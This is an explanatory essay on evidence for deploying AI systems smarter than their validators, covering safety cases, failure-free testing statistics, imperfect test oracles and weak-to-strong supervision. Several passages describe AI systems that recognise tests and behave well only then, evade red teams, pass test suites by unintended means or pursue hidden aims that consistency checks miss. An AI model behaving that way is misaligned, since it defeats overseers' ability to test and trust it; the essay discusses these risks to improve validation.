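# What Validation Evidence Would Justify Deploying a System Smarter Than Its Validators

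## The deployment decision, the safety case and the validators' limits

Before a powerful system is deployed, someone has to decide whether the evidence that it is safe is good enough. A validator is anyone, or any tool, whose judgement decides whether a system is fit to deploy. Validators may be regulators, company boards or outside auditors, and software tools and other AI systems now do part of the judging. Engineers who certify an autopilot know more about flying than it does, and they use that knowledge to design its tests. But some AI systems now do parts of their work better than the experts who would have to check it, which raises the question of what evidence could still justify deploying them.

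### Verification and validation

Engineers check a system in two ways. In verification, they check whether it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. In validation, they check whether it does what people need, which it may not do even if it meets its specification exactly.

An accident at Warsaw airport in September 1993 shows the difference. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain, too fast and with a strong tailwind. Its automatic systems released the ground spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft after landing, only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were under load or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The engines' thrust reversers also needed load on both sides. These rules keep the devices from opening in flight. But the pilots had banked against a crosswind, and the right wheels touched the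 runway nine seconds and about 750 metres before the left ones. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew had no way to override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died. Investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions and counted the braking design as a contributing factor. The braking logic worked as its designers intended, but it tested whether the aircraft was on the ground by checking both main landing gears, and an aircraft that has landed on only one of them does not pass that test.

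Nobody can write a complete specification for an AI model that answers open-ended requests, so its validators have to lean much more on validation.

### The safety case

In nuclear power, aviation and several other industries, developers justify deploying a system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that some of these industries used to treat compliance with design rules as sufficient, but a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led engineers to doubt that it was. Reviewers of a safety case presume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. Usually the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board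 or a regulator decides whether to approve deployment.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) illustrates the parts of a safety case with a small example, of a kind found in some nuclear cases, in which developers run random tests to support a claim that the software is reliable. That claim depends on a more modest one, that the testing was sound. This in turn requires that the test procedure was sound, that the software tested is the software that will run, and that the test oracle is sound. A test oracle is whatever the tester uses to judge whether an output is right, such as a known answer, a rule, an expert or a measured outcome. The *argument* explains why these three claims together establish that the testing was sound. To be conclusive, it needs a further claim that nothing else could have invalidated the tests. The *evidence* supports the claims at the lowest level. For the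 oracle, it is a record of good performance when engineers checked the oracle against the previous version of the software.

That record looks solid until a critic points out that the requirements have changed a little since the previous version. The objection is a defeater, a specific reason why a step in a safety case might be false or might not support its conclusion. To see how much damage it does, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure that they recommend, due to the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

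(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Suppose a sound oracle would produce the good record nine times in ten and an unsound one only one time in ten. The measure is then 0.8, which is strong support. If both would produce it nine times in ten, the measure is zero. The measure is also zero for the changed requirements, because a check against the old version provides no information about them, so evidence that seemed strong gives no support there. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to ask how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, because people building a case for a system tend to read the evidence in its favour. They don't want assessors to put exact numbers on most cases.

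Defeaters can also come from the system's operating environment. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small drone whose developers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. That claim may be false if there is wind shear higher up. They add that defeaters keep appearing after the first version of a case, during audits and maintenance. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says the developer's team must refute each defeater or change the argument or the system to deal with it. The case is incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater it can identify or knowingly accepted it as a remaining doubt.

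### What validators can lose

Deploying a system that is smarter than its validators can still be justified. Chess engines have been stronger than the best human players for about twenty years, and anyone can safely use one. The rules of chess provide a nearly perfect test oracle, so testers can count an engine's wins over thousands of games without being able to explain any of its moves. If the engine fails, the only consequence is a lost game. It can only choose moves, so validators don't have to imagine elaborate ways it might cause harm. It also plays test games the same way it plays any others.

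Other systems lack these advantages, and validators can then become unable to judge the outputs. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, a report on how developers could justify deploying advanced AI, imagine systems that write thousands of pages of specialised research a day, or that propose long amino-acid sequences for a protein-synthesis machine. Validators have no rulebook for scoring such work, and waiting to see what the protein does may be slow or dangerous. Experts can still read the proposal and approve it, but if they would approve a subtly harmful sequence as readily as a good one, their approval is no stronger evidence than the nuclear oracle's record.

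Validators can also lose the ability to foresee how a system might fail. Developers commonly use a red team, a group that plays the attacker and lists ways a system or its users could do harm. A safety case built on that list depends on the claim that the list omits nothing important. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will always miss something, and they ask only that the team be competitive with the users and the system at finding harmful strategies. A system that plans better than the team could find an evasion that no one on the team had thought of. Clymer and colleagues still see some grounds for optimism, because the team knows the countermeasures, can try out attacks repeatedly and can use AI help, while the system may not be free to use all its computing power for evasion. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far those advantages extend.

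Finally, validators may lose the ability to test a system without it anticipating the test. This can happen when the system has what researchers call evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Clymer and colleagues describe an AI system that behaves well until it sees a plausible chance of bringing about the outcome its developers want to prevent, much as a criminal keeps to the law during an investigation. Such a system only needs to know when it is being tested, so validators may lose this ability even if they outmatch the system in every other respect. A dangerous system is then about as likely as a safe one to produce a clean test record, so the record's weight as evidence, on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, drops towards zero however many tests it contains.

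Validators can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. An automatic test suite may score a model's programs well, while the model finds a way to pass that the suite's designers never considered. The loss may also be limited to one domain. A model can be far ahead of its validators in protein design but behind them in judging whether a project is wise. A safety case therefore needs to assess whether the system is smarter than its validators for each ability and each kind of work. If it treats this as one fact about the whole system, it will be wrong somewhere.

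### Four arguments for deployment

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments developers could offer into four categories and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, just as an infant who cannot walk cannot steal the diamond. A control argument is that restrictions such as monitoring or isolation would stop the system even if it could otherwise do harm, as a jail stops a robber. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, like a robber who has become firmly committed to the law. A deference argument is that credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe, as when the diamond's owner takes a security firm's word. They expect developers to use these arguments in this order as systems become more powerful.

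Trustworthiness arguments have two parts. The developer first shows that the system keeps to some safe pattern of behaviour, such as following the developer's rules, wherever evaluators can reliably check it. The developer then has to show that the pattern will continue in use, where the system will meet rare inputs missing from the tests and different conditions. The limit on what evaluators can check matters because they can reliably check less of the system's work as it becomes harder to judge. Clymer and colleagues think a trustworthiness argument for advanced systems will probably need fundamental research advances to have a good margin for error.

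Deference means accepting AI advisers' judgement on questions that the validators cannot settle themselves. The advisers must be both competent and honest. Clymer and colleagues expect competence to be easy to confirm by watching the advisers at work. This seems too hopeful, because validators can check answers only to questions they can settle, and they would be deferring on the others. Establishing honesty mostly requires a trustworthiness argument about the advisers, which raises the same difficulty again.

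### Why inability expires

Developers first relied on arguments that their models were unable to cause serious harm. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a Transformer article from around the start of 2025, said companies had until then reasoned that a model that did badly on a biology quiz would not help anyone build a bioweapon. But by September 2024, two months after the biology test set Lab-Bench came out, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI control organisation, predicted in the article that inability arguments would fail within a year.

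A high quiz score removes a reason for thinking a model harmless, though it doesn't prove the model dangerous. Developers remove more such reasons as they make models more capable, because the skills that make a model useful overlap with those that make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues estimate that a system able to automate half of the cognitive tasks in a large economy would probably have some dangerous capabilities too, such as copying itself across the internet and earning enough money to keep running. They therefore rate tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence that scales poorly to more capable models. Buhl and colleagues account for this limit in their sketch of an early AI safety case. The objective is to keep the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year, and the argument is that the model is unable to cause such an event.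 The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and the software around the model, plus a limited amount of further training. Once the gains exceed that allowance, the developer needs a new safety case.

AI research is one of the capabilities that companies' safety frameworks track, because a system that speeds it up could speed up all the others. In October 2026 a model outperformed human experts at one part of AI research, choosing which experiments to run. In the test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next, within a budget of 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of eight research tasks, to work under the same conditions. For each task, they compared how much computing time the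 model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours where the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be slight or very large, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that are quick and easy to score. This makes TasteVal a little like chess, because hidden test data showed who had done better without anyone having to judge the model's reasoning. Detecting cheating took more effort. An auditor built on Opus 5.5 itself searched every run for scores obtained by forbidden means, and people then checked whatever it flagged.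 It flagged none of the final submissions from the current leading models, but any trick it missed would have counted as a good result.

METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had only ten working days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it with five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, which bears on an inability argument. METR did not try to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties, as a trustworthiness argument would require.

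The lead over experts does not extend to every part of research. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored improvements smaller than that, while another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. TasteVal also does not cover the choice of which problems to work on, which is much harder to score. Anthropic has published a benchmark for judging research proposals, TASTE, which contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's verdicts on which proposal is better about 77% of the time. Those verdicts are human judgements, with no later result to correct them, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

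## Testing: how many trials without failure are enough

The most direct way to find out whether a system is safe is to run it many times and count the failures. But a clean record doesn't prove that the system never fails, because a system that fails rarely can pass a series of tests by luck. Testers can calculate how likely that is and use the result to work out how many trials they need.

Each trial stands for one demand, an occasion on which the system has to act correctly, such as a flight, a drive or a task. Suppose the validators want to show that the probability of failure on each demand is below p. A system that fails with probability p passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A worse system is even less likely to pass them all. For confidence C, the testers choose n so that (1 − p)^n is no more than 1 − C. Taking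 logarithms and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, the bottom is very close to −p. The testers therefore need about 3/p trials without a failure. If p is 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total to support the same claim.

Running 30,000 trials is practical for much software. Whether the resulting claim is good enough depends on how often the system runs and how much harm a failure does. An AI system that handles a million tasks a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 will fail a hundred times a day.

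*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that 95% confidence means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the tests without a failure. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the bound. To calculate that chance, validators must also state what they believed about the failure rate before the tests.

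### When failures must be extremely rare

The most commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not unreasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. But by the 3/p bound, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years of running one system.

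Running many copies of a system at once shortens testing, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

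Engineers can also try to predict a program's reliability from how much it improves as they fix faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last of those bugs would take more than 300,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failure before they can trust the repaired version.

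Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. They imagined an observer with very little prior knowledge, who treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. After t hours without failure, this observer should give the system a probability of

t / (t + s)

of running for another s hours without failure. If s equals t, the probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand, and about one chance in a thousand of a further million.

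Littlewood and Strigini concede that engineers usually know more than this observer. So they calculated what an engineer must have believed before the test if, after a thousand hours without failure, the engineer gives the system even odds of running for another million. In one of their examples, the engineer already gave it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised this to only 50%, so almost all of the confidence had to come from other evidence. Strigini's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes the same point about airliners. Most large types have turned out to have low accident rates, but regulators must judge a new type before it has a record, and the flying done before certification adds almost nothing to a claim of one accident in a billion hours.

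Some designers try to get around the limit with redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can justify the assumption of independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that compared 27 versions of one program, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. Testing can't confirm independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are a thousand times more common than independence implies, yet a century of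 testing would probably not reveal any.

The British nuclear industry worked within the limit by telling assessors, in its guidelines, never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Other writers have since treated such figures as the most anyone can show about software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never proposed a fixed number. The limit depends on the system, what engineers already know about similar ones and how much testing someone can pay for.

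All of this applies to any complex software, including AI systems that cannot outwit their testers. Buhl and colleagues set a target of less than a one in ten million chance of catastrophe a year. To show by testing alone that a system meets this target, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

### How far cars would have to drive

Self-driving cars face the same problem with a less demanding target. In the United States in 2013, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the bound to calculate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are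 much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, testers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion. A small improvement could still save many lives, but testers would struggle to detect it.

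These figures don't account for what the engineers knew before road testing. Zhao and colleagues recalculated the 275 million miles using conservative Bayesian inference, which starts with the least favourable prior consistent with what the assessor is willing to assert, then updates it on the evidence. They got 69 million or 476 million miles, depending on how confident the assessor was beforehand.

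Derek Jones, another member of the safety engineers' mailing list, objected that a fleet of 100 cars was far too small. He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what could justify allowing large numbers of cars onto the road. A fleet of 100,000 could drive those miles only after someone had decided to allow it.

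Waymo's robotaxis now have a record of this kind. By June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. They have had serious crashes, so the calculation for failure-free miles doesn't apply to those. But Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer causing any injury. This is strong evidence about the roads and conditions where Waymo collected it, and most of it became available only after the company had started carrying passengers.

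### Three assumptions behind the bound

The 3/p bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the testers notice every failure. Even a very large number of trials can mislead if any of these assumptions is false.

To make trials resemble real use, testers need to match the system's operational profile, the mix of situations it meets in practice. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that engineers have no general way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Waymo had this kind of problem in November 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure. Similar incidents in May had already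 led to corrective changes. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. Waymo compares its record with human crash rates that exclude freeways, so even its very good results give little reason to think the cars can handle a freeway construction zone.

The system under test also has to stay the same. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles may come from cars that differed from today's. Strigini agrees that it is normally wrong to assume constancy. He still finds the calculation useful because if the evidence cannot support a claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too strong.

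Independence is harder to check. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several ways failures can cluster. A car may enter driving conditions in which it makes one mistake after another, or a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and cause more. Long runs of success can be correlated too, because the system may not have met the bad conditions yet. An AI model's test questions may have a similar problem if thousands of them are rewordings of a few originals.

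To see how much this matters, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two quantities. One is x, the probability of failure on each demand. The other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n clean trials is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

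If λ equals x, a failure doesn't make the next trial more likely to fail, and the formula reduces to the (1 − x)^n of independent trials. If λ is 1, the system repeats its first result forever, and the chance of a clean run is 1 − x however many trials there are. A system that fails one time in ten would then have a 90% chance of passing a million tests, and the tests after the first would add no information. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 300,000 trials instead of 30,000.

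Salako and Zhao also found that further clean trials can sometimes lower the confidence an assessor can justify. Suppose validators are 99% sure they have a good system, which fails once in 100,000 demands on average, with each failure independent of the others. The remaining 1% is for a bad system, which has a 10% chance of failing the first trial and then repeats that result in every later trial. The good system has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million trials without failure, while the bad one has a 90% chance. After a million clean trials, the validators should therefore be more than 99% sure that they have the bad system. They would reach a different conclusion if they had also allowed for a system with no faults, so the result depends heavily on which possibilities they considered before testing.

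### Faster and simulated testing

Testers can sometimes feed a system inputs faster than it would receive them in use. Butler and Finelli calculated how much time this would save if each test took a tenth of a second. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, as a flight controller does, the wait for a first failure at the aviation target remains 1.14 million years. For one that receives a single input a day, the wait falls to 1.3 years, because each hour of use contains far fewer inputs to test. But Butler and Finelli think these savings are optimistic. Slower systems usually do more computing for each input, and testers have to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

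By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini considered very extensive simulated testing feasible because computers had become fast and cheap enough. They expected testing to be limited instead by other doubts, such as whether the test oracle and the software that runs the tests are completely trustworthy. If the oracle accepts wrong answers, the testers will record failures as successes, and running more tests will not correct the error.

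Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as a supplement to road testing, but they expect some uncertainty to remain. Simulated miles count towards the bound only to the extent that the simulation matches real roads. A simulator that leaves out construction closures could run for a billion miles without showing how a car handles them. If engineers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that their simulator omits an important hazard, they have to compare it with real driving to reduce that doubt, because simulating more miles won't.

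## Judging answers and foreseeing failures beyond the testers' competence

Testers can use the 3/p bound only if they notice every failure, which requires a test oracle that recognises wrong outputs. Software engineers call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, compare real oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct outputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. In general, no real oracle can be both, so it will accept some wrong outputs, reject some correct ones, or do both. When testers have no specification or automatic check, they rely on a person who knows roughly what the program should do. That person is a poor oracle once the program is better at the task than they are.

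Two oracles can also give the same verdict on very different grounds. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. It answers "no" for 1900. A tester could check this answer against the calendar rule, under which century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, compare it with another program's answer, or ask a language model. All three checks might confirm the answer, but only the calendar rule would settle a dispute about it.

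Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write test oracles or act as oracles. In just over half, the oracle judges without any specification. Researchers most often evaluated these oracles by how closely they resembled a known oracle, and less often by planting faults and counting how many the oracle caught. Without that count, testers can't work out how strongly a lack of reported failures suggests that the system works.

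### How missed failures weaken a clean record

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the judge, whether a person or a program, misses a fraction m of the failures. The judge then records a failure with probability p(1 − m), and the chance of a clean record over n independent trials is

(1 − p(1 − m))^n.

Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − m)).

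Suppose a reviewer checks 30,000 software patches written by a model and finds nothing wrong. If the reviewer never misses a fault, the testers can claim that fewer than 1 patch in 10,000 is faulty. That bound weakens to 1 in 5,000 if the reviewer misses half of the faulty patches, and to 1 in 1,000 if the reviewer misses nine in ten. In the last case, the reviewer would have to find no fault in 300,000 patches for the testers to get back to 1 in 10,000.

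This would be manageable if the judge missed every kind of failure equally often. But suppose the reviewer spots every patch that crashes and never recognises one kind of security hole, which is present in 1 patch in 100. The record is clean even though the 30,000 patches contain about 300 holes, and it stays clean if the model writes ten times as many patches, with about 3,000 holes. For this kind of failure m is 1, so the denominator is zero and no number of trials gives a bound.

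Testers rarely know whether such a blind spot exists. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, found that testers who ignore missed failures will be too confident in their bound, and that testers can't necessarily reach the confidence they want without very strong assumptions about how well they detect failures. Suppose, for example, that validators think there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious flaw their oracle cannot detect. If a clean record is just as likely with the flaw as without it, that probability stays at 10% after any number of clean trials.

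Testers can estimate m by planting faults and counting how many the judge finds. But somebody has to understand a fault to plant it. If the system makes mistakes too subtle for anyone on the testing team to recognise, the planted faults won't include any like them, and the estimate of m will be too low.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a careful way to use a fallible AI judge. People first label a small sample of a model's outputs, and the AI judge labels the same sample. The comparison gives an estimate of two rates: c, the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f, the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. (The missed fraction m is 1 − c.) The judge then labels a much larger sample. If the model's true failure rate is r, the judge should flag a share of

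f + (c − f)r.

Suppose the developers want to show that a model fails less than 25% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good outputs. If the model failed exactly 25% of the time, the judge would flag about 30% of its outputs. Feng and colleagues set the passing threshold below 30% to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 outputs labelled by the judge and 100 labelled by people, including 25 failures, the model passes only if the judge flags less than about 25% of its outputs. If the developers knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be about 29%. Nearly all of the gap between 30% and 25% comes from the small human sample, so having the judge label a million more outputs would barely raise the threshold.

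The method is much harder to use when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly contain no failures, so the developers can't estimate what share of failures the judge catches. At that failure rate, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good outputs would raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. More importantly, Feng and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth. If the labelers mistake a subtle kind of failure for a success, their measurement of the judge will include the same mistake, and the correction won't remove it.

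### When the answer key is wrong

Judges also reject correct answers, which is a bigger problem when the system is very capable. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations, with answers, from theoretical physicists. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues converted the answers into hard-to-guess numbers so that a program could mark responses.

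OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 problems for under $3 each on average. Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right. The one problem the model failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

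The experts could easily fix the error in the answer key here because the model's answer gave them a reason to look again and they could follow the calculation. If they couldn't have followed it, they might have kept the original marks. Errors in a key also limit how low a failure rate a test can show. If 1 in 100 reference answers is wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail about 1 time in 100, so testers can't use that test to show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

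Rechecking only the disagreements misses cases where the model and the expert make the same mistake, because their answers match and nobody investigates. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely. Testers should therefore also recheck some of the answers that agree with the key.

### Substitutes for a competent judge

Validators who can't judge a system's work directly can still test it on questions whose answers they already have. TheoPhysEval does this, and the answers have to be unpublished because models have memorized so much of the literature. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the problems without web search, although many of them depend on formulas from specialist papers. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests a similar test for less mathematical work, in which testers check whether an AI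 system can reproduce or improve on unpublished conceptual research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Testers could also train a model only on data from before a discovery and see whether the model makes it.

Hidden answers exist only for questions that people have already solved. A system could do well on all of them and still go wrong on the harder questions its developers most want it to answer. Such tests also begin after someone has chosen the question. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists usually reach a calculation with a checkable answer only late in their research, after they have built a theory and chosen a question to answer with it. In their experience, AI agents are not yet good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. They acknowledge that they have not measured this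 and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

Validators can check some answers by waiting to see what happens. If a system gives a 70% chance to each of 1,000 events, about 700 of them should occur, and anyone can count them without understanding how the system made its forecasts. Redwood Research proposes taking a system never trained to forecast and giving it a forecasting task and a large amount of computing power. To do well, the system would have to work out how to combine evidence and divide its effort, and perhaps train a copy of itself for the job. These skills also matter in strategic work that nobody can grade.

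But waiting for the outcome is useful only when it comes soon enough and a bad one does little harm. Validators can't let a system carry out a plan for building a more powerful AI system just to learn whether the plan is safe. They also see the result of only the option they chose. If a system recommends one drug over another and the patients recover, the other drug might still have been better. A randomised trial can answer that question for drugs, but nobody can run one on a decision a government will make only once.

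Other tasks are hard to do and easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer. That check is conclusive because the answer has to satisfy only one condition, whereas a computer program usually has to satisfy many. Testers can confirm on thousands of inputs that a program sorts customer records correctly, but those tests won't reveal whether it also sends copies of the records to someone else. The testers would have to think of that possibility and check for it separately.

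Another weakness of all three kinds of test is that validators choose tasks they can score. A system deployed to do work that people can't score will have a very different operational profile.

#### Consistency checks

Validators can also look for answers that contradict each other. Software engineers do this through metamorphic testing, in which they change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output and check whether it does. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the idea to AI systems whose decisions people can't easily grade. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations to two equivalent positions. GPT-4's forecasts of sports records went both up and down over time, although a record can only improve. An AI model making bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a felony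 to the defendant's criminal record.

In each of these cases, at least one of the answers must be wrong, and the testers don't need to know which. This makes consistency checks unusually helpful when the system is smarter than its validators, because a person who plays chess badly can still see that the engine's answers contradict each other. The checks also take little effort, and a program can run them on any number of inputs.

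*Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) acknowledges that metamorphic testing cannot by itself prove that an output is correct. A forecaster that gives every event a 10% chance and its opposite 90% will pass a check that the two probabilities add up to one, even if the events happen half the time. A chess engine that overvalues bishops will do so on both versions of the board. In the formula, m may be low for careless mistakes but is 1 for any error the system makes consistently. A system pursuing a hidden aim could therefore give the same bad advice every time without failing these tests.

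Testers can look for errors of this kind by comparing several systems, as long as the systems don't share those errors. Mughal and Bilal rank these comparisons by how independent the systems are, with a program from a separate team as the strongest check and several programs written by the same language model as the weakest. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even separate teams can make the same mistakes.

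### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

If none of these substitutes covers the work that a system will do, validators have to argue from the tasks they can check to the ones they can't. Researchers have tested that step by making a weak AI model play the part of the human supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2, mistakes included. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered:

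(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same strong model scores 90% after training on correct answers, the student's training has recovered half of the gap.

GPT-4 did better than its teacher. With a training method that encouraged it to stay confident when it disagreed with the teacher's labels, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. The training recovered much less of the gap at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The result is encouraging because it shows that a strong model can learn what its teacher was trying to teach without copying all of the teacher's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues warned that a model may find human mistakes easier to imitate than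 those of a small model. They also had the right answers to every question, so they could tell that the student had improved. Supervisors of a system doing work that nobody can check would see only that it disagreed with them, which could mean that it was right or that it had learned something they didn't intend.

Redwood Research describes how developers might test AI systems before handing over to them safety research and strategic decisions that people can't check. It assumes that the developers have separately dealt with scheming, evaluation awareness and deliberate tampering with the training data. This leaves the easier problem of finding out whether a system that isn't trying to deceive its testers will do good work where nobody can check it.

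Redwood Research proposes using other fields as stand-ins for the real work. For example, people have worked on string theory for decades, so experts could judge whether an AI system starting from an early stage of the field makes sensible progress. Redwood thinks these analogies would allow the most thorough tests, though they may take a lot of work to set up. It also recommends trying the systems on smaller pieces of the real work, where people are more likely to spot mistakes, and gradually giving them more. Neither method fully covers high-level strategic decisions, which have few good historical examples, so Redwood suggests that people could keep making those decisions for a time.

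Developers would also measure how well good behaviour carries over as checking gets harder. They might train three versions of a model, one supervised only on hour-long tasks, another on day-long tasks and a third on week-long tasks. They could then give all three a month-long task that experts can check with great effort. If the first version does almost as well as the third, the quality of its work doesn't depend much on how closely people supervised it, which gives the developers some reason to expect good work on year-long tasks. If performance drops sharply as supervision gets weaker, they should expect trouble on tasks they can't supervise.

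The same approach can show whether developers are training a system to exploit their mistakes. They choose the training method whose work a quick reviewer scores highest, then have a slower and better reviewer score the same work. If the scores fall by more than the quick reviewer's random errors would explain, the method has probably produced work that exploits that reviewer's weaknesses.

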